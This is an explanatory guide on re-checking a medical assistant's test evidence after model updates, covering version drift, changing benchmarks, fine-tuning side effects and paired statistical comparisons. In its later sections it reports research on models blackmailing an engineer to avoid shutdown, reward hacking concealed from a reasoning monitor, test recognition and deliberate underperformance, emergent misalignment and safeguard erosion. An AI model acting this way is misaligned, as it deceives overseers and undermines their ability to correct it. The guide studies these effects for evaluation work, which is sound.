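1. The model's developers and the people who need it agree on the requirements and write them on a *negotiation card*. Each requirement takes the form of a scenario, which covers what the model receives, from whom and in what circumstances, what should happen, and how to measure it. The software gives each scenario an ID.
2. The developers write test cases. According to MLTE's *model*, a page of its code documentation, a test case has a name, a goal, the IDs of the scenarios it addresses, a measurement and a validator, which compares the measurement with the pass mark.
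3. They run the tests, and the software stores the output as evidence.
4. The software produces a report that presents the results alongside the requirements. If the results are unsatisfactory, the team retrains the model or renegotiates the requirements.

On a MLTE card, R1 might read: "Model receives a dosage question from a patient during normal operations. The answer matches the hospital's dosage list at least 98% of the time." After fine-tuning, staff could run the same test cases on the new checkpoint, and the scenario IDs would link the new results to the same requirements.

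The weak point is how MLTE identifies the model. According to another page of the documentation, MLTE's *context* uses two text fields, a name and a version. If someone at the hospital saved the fine-tuned weights under the old version number, neither field would show the change. Staff could avoid this by using the digest of the weights as the version.

Maffey and colleagues had not yet tested MLTE empirically in 2023. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of 30 qualities that a team might want to test and reports a survey of 22 practitioners. The practitioners named 44 kinds of quality that they test or should test, and said that 70% of these apply to both language models and older kinds of machine learning. This suggests that MLTE's structure suits language models, but the survey collected opinions and did not measure whether the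 tool prevents broken links.

Every Eval Ever has the opposite strengths. Its records, designed mainly for text models, have fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the generation settings, the scoring and, optionally, every question and answer, but none of the main groups of fields is for requirements. It also accepts incomplete records so that it can include older results. The field list reproduced in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) makes the name of the test software compulsory, but the time of the test and the IDs of the test items optional. The hospital could use both systems by putting MLTE's scenario ID in Every Eval Ever's field for additional details and requiring its own staff to fill in the optional fields.

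### When the name stays the same and the model changes

The hospital can compute a digest because it has the weights file. A customer who rents a model over the internet usually has only a name, and one name can cover several models. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July model of the same name. The system card distinguishes them by month. Even "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)" does not identify exactly what was tested, because the hacking tests in that card used near-final checkpoints instead of the released models. OpenAI states that it added no new training designed to improve hacking ability between those checkpoints and the released models.

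Many providers offer *version pinning*, which lets a customer request a fixed version, usually by a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. This protects the customer from a planned upgrade under a general name. It doesn't guarantee that everything behind the dated name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists changes that a provider could still make:

- new hardware or serving software;
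- adjustments to the model in response to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat its safeguards;
- quantisation to save money;
- a lighter model at busy times.

Nor does pinning keep a model available after the provider retires it.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains why customers can't rely on the usual methods for identifying a hidden model. One of these, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight prompts. But such methods combine many answers to average out the variation within each model, and customers need to see that variation to detect drift in a model whose name hasn't changed.

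Other methods detect the drift itself. Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that these can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. It uses prompts for which two or more words are almost tied as the most likely answer, so a tiny change in the model can change which word it gives. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports changes found this way in hosted models over 23 days.

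An alarm from such a monitor shows that something has changed, but not whether the change affects dosage answers or referrals. If the hospital rented its model, it would have to treat every result based on the model's answers as lapsed until staff had investigated. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because a monitor tries only a few prompts. The hospital should run the monitor on the day of each test and keep the readings with the results, so that staff can compare later readings with them.

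### When the test changes

In its August system card, OpenAI warns that "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time", so readers should generally not compare the new scores directly with those in earlier system cards.

A new scoring rule alone can change a result. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, can reward long answers, so the company adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment raised the August GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 52.1 to 55.0 because its answers were short. On the version of the test for clinicians, where its answers were longer, the adjustment lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. Comparing an adjusted score with an unadjusted one would therefore show a difference of two or three points even for identical sets of answers.

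Replacing a grader model, such as the one that scores plain language for R5, can have the same effect. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking grader models against human judgements on a representative sample. The hospital should repeat this check whenever the grader changes.

A test's items can change while its name stays the same. When Batzner and colleagues reran one benchmark with its original recipe, they got entirely different examples because the data-processing software now put the rows in a different order. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench 1.0, a hacking benchmark, because of technical problems. It disclosed the number, but a record that gave only "CVE-Bench 1.0" would not have shown that challenges were left out. A digest of the list of items used would reveal both kinds of change.

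Version numbers can also show how serious a change is. Under the scheme the Network recommends, the first number increases after a significant change to the test's design, the second after an addition or adjustment, and the third after a bug fix. A new dosage list should increase the first number, because answers that used to be correct may now be dangerous.

Testers often drop a test once it is *saturated*, meaning the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. For its August update, OpenAI retired two scenarios from its cyber range, a set of simulated networks that a model tries to break into. It gave saturation as one reason and said that other scenarios cover the same skills. The totals for older models match the 13 remaining scenarios. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, passes 10 of them, or 76.9%. If it also passed the two retired scenarios, its total would be 12 of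 15, or 80%.

The new model, the August GPT-5.6 Sol, has no result for one of the 13 scenarios, so its total of 83.3% is 10 passes out of 12. GPT-5.5 Thinking's total of 92.3% is 12 out of 13, so the two totals are not directly comparable. On the 12 scenarios that both models completed, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 83.3% and GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 91.7%.

A test for a safety requirement remains useful when it is saturated, whereas a saturated test meant to rank models can sensibly be dropped. R2's test produced 250 referrals in 250 answers, and the hospital needs a referral in every one. Rerunning the test after an update would show any missed referrals. Staff should retire it only if another test would catch the same failures.

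Test items can also leak into the training data. The test file and its digest stay the same, but the score now partly reflects memorized answers. At the hospital, this could easily happen by accident if the clinicians who write the fine-tuning examples borrow from the 400 dosage questions, especially the four that the current model got wrong.

Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate certification team hold the test data. Developers submit a model and get back results and a general description of its failures, but never the failed images. All the images from one landing go into the same dataset, since two frames taken a second apart are nearly identical. The equivalent rule for the hospital would be to keep all rewordings of a question in the same dataset. Comparing the digests of individual questions would find exact copies, but not rewordings.

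### Running the old model on the new test

When a test changes, the best remedy is to run the old model on the new version too, with the same items, grader and settings. OpenAI does this for many of its tests. Its August tables for disallowed content give new scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI notes that these scores may differ slightly from those it published when it launched the models.

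The comparison still depends on choosing and naming the right older model. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant was in use before the update, but it is missing from the table of attacks hidden in tool output. The table of health scores has a single column for "GPT-5.5 Instant", with no version given.

R1 shows how to read such a comparison when the requirement itself has moved. Suppose that the November dosage list changes the correct answer to 30 of the 400 questions, all of which the current model used to get right. These are invented results for both models on the new test:

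| Questions | Current model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with a new correct answer | 0 | 30 |
| 370 with the same correct answer | 366 | 364 |
| All 400 | 366 (91.5%) | 394 (98.5%) |

The fine-tuned model passes and looks far better overall, but its whole advantage comes from the 30 questions that the hospital retrained it to answer. It gets two fewer of the other 370 right, and a statistical test is needed to judge whether that difference is meaningful.

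Another bias comes from how testers collect items. OpenAI built some of its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, including conversations in which users had reported factual errors. An older model is bound to do poorly on a collection of its own mistakes, so a new model could score higher without being better in general. The effect was probably small in this update, because GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on both the reported conversations and two other sets of prompts. The hospital would face the same problem if it added the current model's failures to R1's test. It could report the score on those questions separately.

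### When the old model is gone

The hospital can keep its old checkpoint, along with the software and settings needed to run it. Customers of a hosted model may lose access when the provider retires it. What they can still do depends on what they saved:

- If only the grader has changed, they can use the new one to score the old model's saved answers.
- If some items have changed, they can compare the two models on the items that both have answered, as with the 12 hacking scenarios.
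- If the whole test is new but they kept the old one and its grader, they can run the new model on both. The old test gives the comparison, and the new one gives a baseline for next time.

These options need the individual answers or the original test, so a record with only the total score would rule out all three.

If none of these is possible, testers can estimate statistically how the old model would have done on the new items, using other models that have answered both the old and the new ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes how those models' answers put all the items on one scale of difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the simplest formula for this, the Rasch model. If a model has ability *a* and an item has difficulty *d*, the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). For example, if the old model's answers to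 the old items imply an ability of 2, its estimated chance of success on a new item with a difficulty of 1 is 73%.

The result is a prediction, and it needs far more data than a hospital has. The calibrations in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* used between 3,467 and 4,680 models per benchmark. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* warns that the estimates become unreliable for models much stronger or weaker than those used to build the scale. It keeps only items that at least one of those models answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. This filter would probably remove R2's descriptions of emergencies, which any acceptable model should handle every time.

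Without a usable comparison, staff can still use the pass mark to check whether the new model meets R1, but they cannot tell which dosage questions the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong.

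## Working out which requirements an update puts in doubt

The hospital's staff can't trace a change in the weights to particular requirements, but they can use how the same kind of change affected other models to predict where the fine-tuned assistant is most likely to have got worse. They can then decide which tests to run first and identify which tests they lack. The prediction can be wrong, so it never counts as evidence that the assistant meets a requirement.

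### A procedure for scoping the update

1. Name every change in the release. If the hospital fine-tunes its model and then quantises it to fit a cheaper server, it has made two changes, each with its own side effects.
2. List the requirements whose evidence depends on the weights.
3. Look up what researchers have found about the side effects of each change, and how closely their models and data resemble the hospital's.
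4. Run the current model on the new training questions and compare its answers with those in the training data. The differences show which behaviour the training will push against.
5. Find out whether any of the training imitates a test, and whether the new model might recognise the test.
6. Give each old result one of three verdicts: presume that it still holds, doubt it, or neither, if the evidence doesn't point either way. Write down the reasons before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

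At the hospital, the second step puts R1 (dosage), R2 (emergency referrals), R4 (no help with weapons) and R5 (plain language) on the list. Only R3 (access control) stays off it.

### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

The best-known warning about this kind of change is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned two models on general-purpose collections of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how many got a 5, the most harmful grade.

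| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The damage was consistently worse for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. A short test that left out those four categories would have made the update look much safer.

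Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of refusals into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to around 20%, still several times the original 5.5%. The hospital should still doubt R4 even if it takes this precaution.

Later work supports the warning but makes it less general. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small open models and gave them 440 unsafe instructions. For every combination of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models complied substantially more often than the original. The researchers also had one model write its own answers to the training questions and then trained it on those. Compliance rose far less, which suggests that new content caused most of the increase, rather than the training process itself. The hospital is fine-tuning because its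 guidelines are new, so it can't count on the smaller increase.

Fraser and colleagues also repeated each training run with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The hospital therefore can't test one fine-tuned checkpoint and release another trained the same way.

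A year later, the same Canadian research group reported more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five harmless datasets, using four combinations of settings for each pairing of model and dataset, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes through the data and then declined. By the fifth pass, only the smallest model was worse on average than at the start. The two largest were about level, and the other had improved.

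Some of the apparent damage came from the grader, Llama Guard. Models trained to answer multiple-choice or yes/no questions began to give one-letter or one-word replies to the safety questions too, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. These are false alarms for R4, but such replies would be real failures for R2, because a patient who describes chest pain and gets the reply "B" has not received a referral. The format of the training answers can therefore put a requirement in doubt even when their content is unrelated to it.

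The two studies also scored answers differently. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model fulfilled the request, while the later study mainly counted answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to the same checkpoints, they got conflicting results about the effect of fine-tuning. The later study shows that harmless fine-tuning doesn't weaken every model's safeguards, but it doesn't refute the earlier study.

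### Looking for the behaviour that training changes

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model responds to a training question before training with how the training answer teaches it to respond. This is a better guide to safety damage than whether the training data looks harmful. In tests on three small models, ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. Harmless questions that the model at first tended to refuse, paired with helpful answers, did much more. Training on these pairs taught the model to replace refusals with answers, and this behaviour could spread to harmful requests.

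This is the reason for the fourth step of the procedure. Suppose a parent asks, "My son has had two doses, when can he have the next?" The current assistant tells the parent to ring the emergency line, but the answer in the new training data is a dosage interval. Clinicians approved the example, and nothing in it is harmful. A few hundred like it could still teach the model to give a number instead of a referral, and nobody would think of R2 while reading them. Staff can find such cases in an afternoon by running the current model on the training questions and counting how often it gives a refusal or referral where the training answer does not.

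The count is only a reason to look closer. Wang and colleagues studied refusals, not medical referrals, and the habit did not always spread. A model kept most of its other refusals when it could satisfy the training examples with a narrow rule. In one experiment with nine versions of the training data, the model's initial refusal rate on the training questions barely predicted the damage by itself (a rank correlation of 0.10).

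There is also no agreed explanation of why harmless training weakens safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several from earlier research: safety training may affect mainly the first few words of an answer or a small part of the weights, or it may fade because the original training, which used far more data, pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The hospital could not use any of these explanations to predict which of its requirements will fail first.

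Training on human preferences is meant to improve answers in general, but it too has side effects. In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to a version of Mistral 7B. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the new answer in 56% of cases and the old one in 24%.

### Fine-tuning on flawed examples

Errors in a narrow set of training examples can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

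Several papers from 2026 show how much it depends on the details:

- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight open-weight models by how readily narrow training misaligns them. The scores cover almost the full range of the measure, down to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Those two are the newest of the eight, but the other models don't follow a consistent trend by age.
- *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment after a change of format alone, from requests for advice to code or the other way round.
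- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a handful of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once. Most of that turned out to be an effect of the length of the answers. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.
- *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment mostly grew as the model fitted the narrow training data more closely.

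These results matter to the hospital if a batch of guideline examples contains dangerous doses. A few typing errors among thousands of correct answers are very different from a dataset of bad answers, and probably wouldn't make the assistant hostile. But running the training well gives no protection if the data is bad, since models that fit their training data more closely tended to be more misaligned. A quick repair with a few corrected examples also needs a proper test.

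The findings also show a gap in the hospital's requirements. None of the five covers how the assistant behaves on questions outside medicine, which is where Betley and colleagues saw the change. Even if staff reran every test on file, they would not notice a similar change in the assistant. The hospital needs a requirement for general conduct, and a test with open-ended questions unrelated to dosage.

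Another model's benchmark score is a poor reason to relax, even if it is close to zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also found that the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by as much as 0.265 for Qwen3-8B, and that two models lost more than five percentage points of capability. The narrow training could therefore make a model less able to meet R5 and R1, even if its values seemed unaffected.

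Looking inside a model for a sign of misalignment could spare staff from testing it on many questions, but they can't yet use a detector built for one kind of training to clear a model that has had another. Earlier researchers had found similar internal patterns in models misaligned by different datasets, and hoped that one pattern would work for all of them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that patterns from models trained on bad advice resembled each other but had little in common with those from models trained on code. In one case, removing the pattern taken from an insecure-code model made another model more misaligned.

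### The same fine-tuning on a new base model

Next year the hospital may replace the base model and repeat its fine-tuning with the same examples. This counts as a new change for scoping, and the history of the last update is only a hint about which requirements are in doubt, because the side effects may differ. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could come out with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed. What a model learns from the hospital's examples may therefore depend on training that the hospital never sees.

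### Distillation

A distilled model starts with no test results of its own. Staff might hope to show that it is harmless by reading its training data, since harmless data from a well-tested assistant ought to produce a harmless model.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes a way for this to fail. The researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out anything that referred to it. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. They did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models.

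Because of that condition, the hospital should first ask whether the small model and the current assistant share a base. If they do, a reviewer could read all 100,000 training answers, find nothing wrong, and still miss a fault that the answers pass on. If the bases differ, hidden faults of this kind appear not to be passed on, though the student can still learn ordinary errors from the teacher's answers.

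The result concerns traits that pass unnoticed from one model to another. It isn't evidence that good behaviour transfers equally well, so the current assistant's 250 referrals in 250 answers are weak evidence of whether the small model will do the same. The result does affect the hospital's records, because the entry for R1 has one field for the parent model and a distilled model has two parents, the one whose weights it started from and the one whose outputs it learned from. If staff later discover a fault in the teacher, they will need both names to find every model that may have inherited it.

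### Quantisation

Engineers usually check a quantised model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) shows that this comparison can miss changes in individual answers, because some go from right to wrong while a similar number go from wrong to right, so the total barely moves.

An unchanged score on R1 could hide up to four new wrong doses at the hospital. The current model matches the dosage list on 396 of 400 questions, and a quantised copy that corrected all four errors but made four new ones would also score 396. R2's score is already 250 out of 250, so there are no errors to correct and any new error will lower the total. A test with a perfect score is therefore more sensitive to errors introduced by quantisation than one with a score of 80%.

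There is less evidence about refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggesting that 2-bit quantisation makes models more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit quantisation does. In Fraser and colleagues' own control run, a model stored in 4 bits and trained on its own answers became only slightly more harmful than the base model. This is weak and indirect evidence that 4-bit storage does limited harm, and it comes from one very small model. A hospital that quantises to 4 bits has no good reason either to presume that R4 still holds or to expect it to fail.

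### When training makes a test stop standing for its requirement

A good enough test would reveal all the side effects described so far. But some training raises the test score without making the model meet the requirement any better. This can happen even when the test file, the grader and the pass mark stay the same and nobody has copied a test item into the training data.

Anthropic's researchers describe a clear case. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop the company's Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They began by generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. Averaged over three such tests, the rate of bad behaviour moved like this:

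| Training | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| The same method with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |

This kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The researchers call it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, had this training and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had the training.

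The researchers also trained on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved results on the original tests as much as 85 million tokens of the imitation dilemmas, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. A rise in a test score is therefore stronger evidence when the training data was very different from the test. The experiments used two of Anthropic's smaller model classes, and the researchers say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

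The hospital could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the fine-tuned assistant misses three referrals in R2's test. Staff write 200 new descriptions of emergencies in the same style as the test, train the assistant on them, and the score returns to 250 out of 250. The nurses who wrote the test describe symptoms clearly and in order, but a frightened patient may write "dad gone grey and sweaty wont sit down". The second perfect score is much weaker evidence than the first that the assistant can handle messages like that, because the assistant has now been trained on descriptions in the nurses' style. Staff need a second set of test emergencies, written by different people, which the training team never sees.

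The update puts R1 in less doubt, even though the guideline examples are dosage questions much like its 400 test items. Kutasov and colleagues accept direct training for narrow faults, and matching doses to a list is a narrow task. If the test questions cover the whole list, a higher score means more doses are right. No such list covers every emergency, so R2's test can only sample them.

#### A penalty that hides the evidence

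In an example from Google, the weakened evidence was the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why the company does not penalise what a model writes there. In one small training run, a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task) had accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

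Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who checked for hacks only by reading the reasoning would therefore have missed a growing share of them, while the drop in hacking-related words looked like progress. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

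The run was small and did not feed into any released model, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, when the evidence for a requirement is that a monitor flagged nothing suspicious in the model's reasoning, anyone relying on it has to ask whether the update's training could have put pressure on that reasoning. If so, they should doubt the old finding and be wary of a new one.

#### Tests that the model recognises

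A test result is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use. A new model may be better than the old one at distinguishing the two, in which case an unchanged test measures something different. The model may behave carefully because it detects the test, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities. Developers now include this in safety assessments. For example, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

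A model can recognise a test if its training data described it. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in that training data. Many later models will have been trained after its publication. When the hospital moves to a newer base model, it should check whether any of its tests, or the developer's tests behind R4, were public before that model's training data ended.

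The hospital's own tests are private, but the model may still recognise them as tests by their style. Staff could rewrite some of R2's descriptions to look like real messages, keeping the same symptoms, and compare the referral rates. A gap would be a reason to distrust the results from the original, tidier descriptions, whether the model recognised them as tests or just reads untidy text poorly. Finding no gap would be mildly reassuring.

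### Is it simpler to rerun everything?

A reader could fairly object that scoping is a waste of time. Training a model on dosages can weaken its refusals, training it on number sequences can pass on another model's liking for owls, and nobody can say in advance which answers will change. If any update can change any behaviour, the objection goes, the only sound policy is to rerun every test.

The objection is mostly right for the requirements that depend on the model's answers. This research isn't strong enough to justify skipping a retest of any of them on the grounds that the training was about something else. The hospital also has the resources to rerun its tests. A program scores R1 and a grader model scores R5. If a nurse needs two minutes for each answer, R2 takes a little over eight hours.

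But rerunning every test on file would still miss some problems. The hospital has no test of its own for R4, the requirement with the strongest published warnings, so a full rerun would not check it. Nor would it catch odd behaviour on questions outside medicine, which no requirement covers. And if the training had imitated R2's test, the rerun would produce a misleadingly good score for R2. In each case the staff need a new test, and they would find that out only by scoping the update.

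Scoping also helps staff decide which tests to run first and how much testing each checkpoint needs. They will probably produce several candidate checkpoints before choosing one to release. They can run the quick tests, and those whose earlier results are most in doubt, on every candidate, and save the full set for the chosen checkpoint. Deciding whether to repeat a test is harder when it takes weeks of expert work, and some developers let the old results stand.

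The premise is also too strong, because the effects vary a great deal but not at random. They were larger for some categories of harm than others and depended on the format of the data, and subliminal learning appeared only when the teacher and student models shared a base model. These patterns can help decide which requirements to check most closely, but they are too unreliable to justify skipping any.

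### The scoping table

The table gives a starting verdict for each kind of change. "Presume" means the evidence supports keeping the old result until a test contradicts it. "Doubt" means the evidence supports expecting a possible failure. "Neither" means the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Kind of change | The trained task (R1) | Refusals and referrals (R2, R4) | Style and clarity (R5) | Controls outside the model (R3) |
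|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless examples | Doubt: the training is meant to change these answers | Doubt: refusals weakened in many models, though not all | Doubt if the training answers have an unusual format, otherwise neither | Presume |
| Fine-tuning on flawed examples | Doubt | Doubt: the effect ranges from almost none to very large | Doubt: coherence fell in all eight models of one benchmark | Presume |
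| Old fine-tuning recipe on a new base model | Neither | Doubt: the same examples can teach different values | Neither | Presume |
| Distillation | Neither | Neither, but doubt any claim that rests only on clean data if the two models share a base | Neither | Presume |
| Quantisation to 4 or 8 bits | Presume the total, doubt individual answers | Neither | Neither | Presume |
| Quantisation to 2 bits | Neither | Doubt, on limited evidence | Neither | Presume |
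| Training on cases like the test | Neither: a new pass is good evidence if the test covers the whole task | Doubt, even after a new pass | Neither | Presume |
| Penalty that reaches written reasoning | Neither | Doubt if the evidence came from reading the reasoning | Neither | Presume |

Only the last column has the same verdict in every row. That verdict is based on the design of R3's test rather than on an experiment, and it holds only while the access control is separate from the model. Most of the other cells are based on small open models or a single developer's work, so staff should replace a verdict when they have results from their own updates.

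The first row applies to the guideline update. R4 needs attention first because it is in doubt and has no test. The staff could begin with a published set of unsafe instructions, such as the 440 that Fraser and colleagues used, and add their own questions about weapons. R2 comes next, and its test would be a second set of emergencies described in patients' own words. Both tests are new, so the staff will have to run them on the current model too.

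## Testing the new model against the old one

Once both checkpoints have answered the same questions, staff can compare the answers one by one. Total scores alone can hide losses after fine-tuning, as they can after quantisation.

Suppose the staff collect 1,000 messages that patients sent last year. They leave out any message whose correct answer the new guidelines have changed, and clinicians mark each model's answers right or wrong. These results are invented:

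| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 90.0% to 91.5%, a net gain of 15 correct answers. The new model correctly answers 55 questions that the old one got wrong (*positive flips*) and gets 40 wrong that the old one answered correctly (*negative flips*).

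Real comparisons show the same pattern. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right was typically about five times the change in the total score. The two models had identical total scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

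### Two versions of the negative flip rate

Researchers calculate the rate of negative flips in two ways. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of items, which gives the hospital 40 / 1,000, or 4.0%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 40 / 900, or 4.4%. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the old model's accuracy.

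The two percentages are close here because the old model was good, but they can be far apart when the old model is poor. Sheng and Lu compared two versions of the open model Mistral 7B on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. The newer version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the older one had solved, which is 55.2% of those problems but only 5.0% of the full set. The overall score still rose by 1.8 points.

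Reporting flips as a share of all items is convenient because the positive share minus the negative share equals the change in the score. For a requirement, the share of previously correct items that the new model gets wrong is more useful, because it shows how much of what used to work has stopped working.

### Is the difference more than chance?

The usual test for this kind of comparison is McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the models disagree. If neither model is better overall, a flip is as likely to be negative as positive. With *b* negative flips and *c* positive ones, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). For the hospital this is (40 − 55)² / 95, or about 2.37. That is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the gain of 1.5 points could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.12).

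Comparing the two models' totals as if they came from separate sets of questions would make the test less sensitive. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show that in a typical case, with accuracy near 50% and about 10% of answers flipping, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. A tester could then dismiss a real decline as noise. They recommend an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only for deterioration. On several large benchmarks combined, the test detected drops as small as 0.3 points.

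Sixty of the messages ask about doses and so bear on R1. The old model got all 60 right and the new one got 54, so there were six negative flips and no positive ones. With so few flips, the probability is better calculated exactly. If flips in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, so the loss on dosage is significant even though the total score went up.

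The other 940 messages have 34 negative flips and 55 positive ones, which gives a statistic of 4.96, a significant improvement. The update made the assistant better at most things but worse at the one it was trained for, and the total hid both changes.

R1's formal test showed little sign of the problem. On the 370 questions whose correct answers had not changed, the new model got two fewer right than the old one. However many individual results flipped in each direction to produce that difference, *p* is at least 0.5. A likely explanation is that the test questions are more tidily worded than the patients' messages.

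Staff who run a separate significance test for every topic may find apparent losses that are due to chance. With 20 independent topics and no real change, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 is about 64%. The Holm correction, a standard remedy, multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests. If R1 were one of four requirements tested, its 0.03 would become 0.125. Staff should decide before testing which comparisons matter most. But they don't need a significant result to act on a wrong dose, and clinicians should read all six failures regardless.

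### What a clean record shows

The old model's 60 correct answers out of 60 did not show that it was always right about doses. If its true failure rate was *f*, its chance of passing *n* independent questions was (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
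|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 250 (R2's test) | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a test finds no failures in *n* answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3 / *n*. R2's record of 250 referrals in 250 answers is therefore consistent with an assistant that misses as many as 12 emergencies in every 1,000. The new model failed on six of 60 dosage messages, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.8% to 20.5% for its true failure rate on such messages.

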